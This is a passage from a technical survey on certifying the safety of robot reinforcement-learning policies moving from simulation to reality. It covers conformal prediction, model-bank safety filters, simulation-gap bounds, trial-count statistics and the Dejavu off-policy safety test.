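The residual must also come from an observation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies the same update to the inconsistency between successive estimates of the safety value. This inconsistency stayed at zero for several steps in the slippery zone, because a critic trained on the wrong model can still produce consistent estimates. Some errors cannot be observed directly. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) addresses robots that update their dynamics model without measuring the rates of change it predicts, a case where the standard method is insufficient.

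Prediction errors on the real system can show which models in an ensemble fit it best. *LBA-CBF* (2026) describes a safety filter that ranks a bank of possible dynamics models by their recent prediction errors. A tolerance setting determines how many models the filter must guard against, from only the best match to the entire bank. A robot could therefore start by allowing for every floor in its simulators and later rule out those that do not fit its motion. The safety guarantee requires the bank to be adequate, so it does not cover physics that every model omits. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* similarly infers the environment from recent transitions and makes the policy less cautious as the estimate improves.

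All these methods react to changed physics only after the robot has taken a step under it. At 15 observations per second, a car moving at 3 m/s travels 20 cm between observations.

### Mapping the gap in advance

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, published in March 2026, takes the opposite approach and measures the model's error throughout the state space before designing a controller. Let $f_i(s,a)$ be dimension $i$ of the next state according to a simple mathematical model, and $\hat s'_i$ the random outcome in the more realistic system. The goal is a function $G_i$ with

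$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\hat s'_i]-f_i(s,a)\big|\le G_i(s,a)\qquad\text{for every state and command.}$$

The method covers the state space with a grid, runs the realistic system many times from each grid point with each command in a finite list, and averages the outcomes. It then fits the lowest function of a chosen form that lies above all the measured gaps. It adds a margin for noise in the averages, which requires a known limit on the variance, and another for states between grid points, which requires Lipschitz constants for both systems. As with the Gaussian-process guarantees, the smoothness requirement means the method doesn't cover a foot catching a stair edge.

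In the main example, the realistic system is a TurtleBot in the Gazebo simulator, so the experiment measures a gap between two models. Measuring the gap on a real robot is left to future work and would be slow. The example runs each of 441 commands 1,000 times, for a hundredth of a second each time. That takes about 74 minutes of motion for a single grid point, not counting the time to return the robot to exactly the same state before each run. At the stated spacing, the grid needs at least 4.9 million points.

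From one starting state, the new controller had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, while a controller from an earlier version of the method, which ignored randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000. The stated guarantee of about 96% is harder to accept. It covers only the average next state, so an individual run could still collide. The proof also bounds the chance of a misleading average for only one state and command at a time, but the controller relies on the averages for all of them. At the reported failure probability of 0.28%, the sum over the 441 commands at a single grid point already exceeds 100%. The published limit on the position error is about 11 cm per step, although the robot moves at most 1 cm per step. No controller could be guaranteed to reach a target with errors that large, so the limit does not explain why this one succeeded.

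### How much do ten successful trials prove?

The most direct use of a real robot is to run the new policy and count violations. If the true violation rate per trial is $p$, the probability of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the $p$ for which this probability is 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

| Trials without a violation | Violation rate still possible |
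|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The five or ten real trials that As and colleagues used to judge their penalty weights can expose a bad policy, but they can't show that violations are rare. Showing that the violation rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a violation, or 473 if one occurs. The trials must also resemble the conditions in which the policy will later be used.

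This calculation doesn't require a dynamics model, a smoothness assumption or a measure of model disagreement. Its main drawback is that the robot has to run a policy that may be unsafe.

### Testing a policy before it runs

Tangri and Calliess avoid this risk with Dejavu, published in November 2026. The robot must already have a safe *baseline policy*. The engineer trains a candidate policy in simulation and estimates its cost on the real robot from recordings of the baseline.

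The estimate uses *importance sampling*. Suppose that in some state the baseline brakes with probability 0.5 and the candidate with probability 0.6. Recordings in which the baseline braked then count 1.2 times, and the others 0.8 times. Over several steps the weights multiply, so the candidate's expected cost is

$$C_{p^\star}(\tilde\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{p^\star,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\rho_t\,c_t\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)},$$

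where $\pi$ is the baseline and $\tilde\pi$ the candidate. The real dynamics do not appear in the weights, because they are the same for both policies and cancel. No simulator is involved either. The baseline must, however, choose its actions partly at random and sometimes take every action the candidate might take.

The weights can become very large. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps gives a product of about 21,000, and a few such recordings would dominate the average. Dejavu therefore trains each candidate to stay close to the baseline and caps the product at 2.7, so large improvements have to be made through a series of small ones.

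The next step is to decide when the recordings are sufficient. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a number of trials fixed in advance, and an engineer who keeps checking until the result looks good will pass too many unsafe policies. Dejavu uses an *anytime-valid test*, which permits checking after every batch. It works like a bet that the candidate's cost is below the budget. Let $Y$ be the weighted cost of one recording as a fraction of its largest possible value, and $m$ the budget as the same fraction. The bettor starts with a capital of 1, and each recording multiplies it by

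$$1+b\,(m-Y),$$

where the stake $b$ is fixed before the recording is seen. If the candidate's true average is at or above the budget, the bet is at best fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The candidate passes when the capital gets there. With $m=0.5$, $b=1$ and recordings that all have $Y=0.2$, each one multiplies the capital by 1.3. It passes 20, the threshold for $\alpha=5\%$, after 12 recordings.

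Real tests need far more recordings. On Tangri and Calliess's simulated running task, the budget is 5 and the largest possible weighted cost is 272, so $m$ is only 0.018 and even a recording with no cost raises the capital by less than 1%. By their formulas, a candidate that never incurred a cost would need at least 427 recordings of 1,000 steps to pass the first test. A candidate with an expected cost of 2.5 would need about 850 on average, or almost five hours of data at 50 steps per second. Halving the gap between the expected cost and the budget roughly doubles the number of recordings needed.

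A series of tests also needs a limit on its combined error. If 20 candidates are slightly unsafe and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Dejavu divides a fixed error allowance among all future tests in shares of $\tfrac12,\tfrac16,\tfrac1{12}$ and so on, which add up to 1. When a candidate passes, its test's share goes to later tests, and when one fails, the next test can reuse the recordings. With the published settings, the probability of ever deploying a policy whose expected cost exceeds the budget is at most 10%, however many updates follow.

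This guarantee does not depend on the simulator's quality, but a poor simulator increases the amount of data needed. If the simulator is too optimistic, it produces candidates whose real cost is close to the budget or above it. Those close to the budget need more recordings, and those above it almost always fail.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on running, navigation and a frozen-lake grid, with 20 training runs each. The "real" system was another simulator with different settings, such as stronger motors. Dejavu kept its safety guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SPiDR, whose penalty weight had to be tuned on the target system. Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million steps from the target system on the running task (53 hours at 50 steps per second), 8.7 million on navigation and 0.8 million on the lake. A robot that is already working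 produces such data without extra risk, but a new robot has no baseline policy to record data from.

The guarantee assumes that the weights never reach the cap, because a capped weight makes the candidate look safer than it is. On the running task, the average weight after capping was 0.80 instead of 1. If that loss were the same at every step, the estimate could in the worst case be too low by 20, four times the budget. The policies there were safe when Tangri and Calliess measured their true costs, but the proof does not strictly cover them. The proof also assumes that the recordings are independent and that the dynamics never change, so it would not cover a policy certified in summer once the yard is icy.

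### Choosing what to test

Real tests are expensive, and disagreement can help choose which candidates to test. Tangri and Calliess suggest that methods such as SPiDR could supply Dejavu's candidates. If SPiDR's penalty lowers a candidate's real cost, the candidate is further below the budget and needs fewer recordings. If disagreement misses an error, the test should still reject an unsafe candidate. They did not try this combination, and their candidates came from a single simulator without a penalty.

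An engineer can also use real recordings to rank candidate policies before running any of them on the real system. In *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020) studied policies for a robot hand that turns a block. For each policy, they trained a dynamics model in the same simulators and measured how badly it predicted about 500 recorded real trajectories. For three policies from one training run, the error score fell from 80.7 to 61.6 and then 59.4, while the average number of successful turns rose from 1.6 to 3.4 and 4.0. The score could help an engineer avoid testing the worst candidates, but it is too coarse to separate good ones, since two other policies with scores of 59.5 and 59.4 averaged 16.5 and 30.7 turns.

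Engineers can also use disagreement to choose test conditions. If simulators disagree most about a fast turn on a smooth floor, trying that turn early may expose a bad policy in a few trials. Some tests should still cover situations where the simulators agree, because an error they share would otherwise go unnoticed. Trials chosen this way can't be entered in the table above, because their violation rate is not the rate in normal use. The table needs a separate set of trials drawn at random from the conditions in which the robot will work. Dejavu similarly requires that a candidate not be trained or chosen with the recordings used to test it, so an engineer who ranks candidates on real data has to record more for the test.
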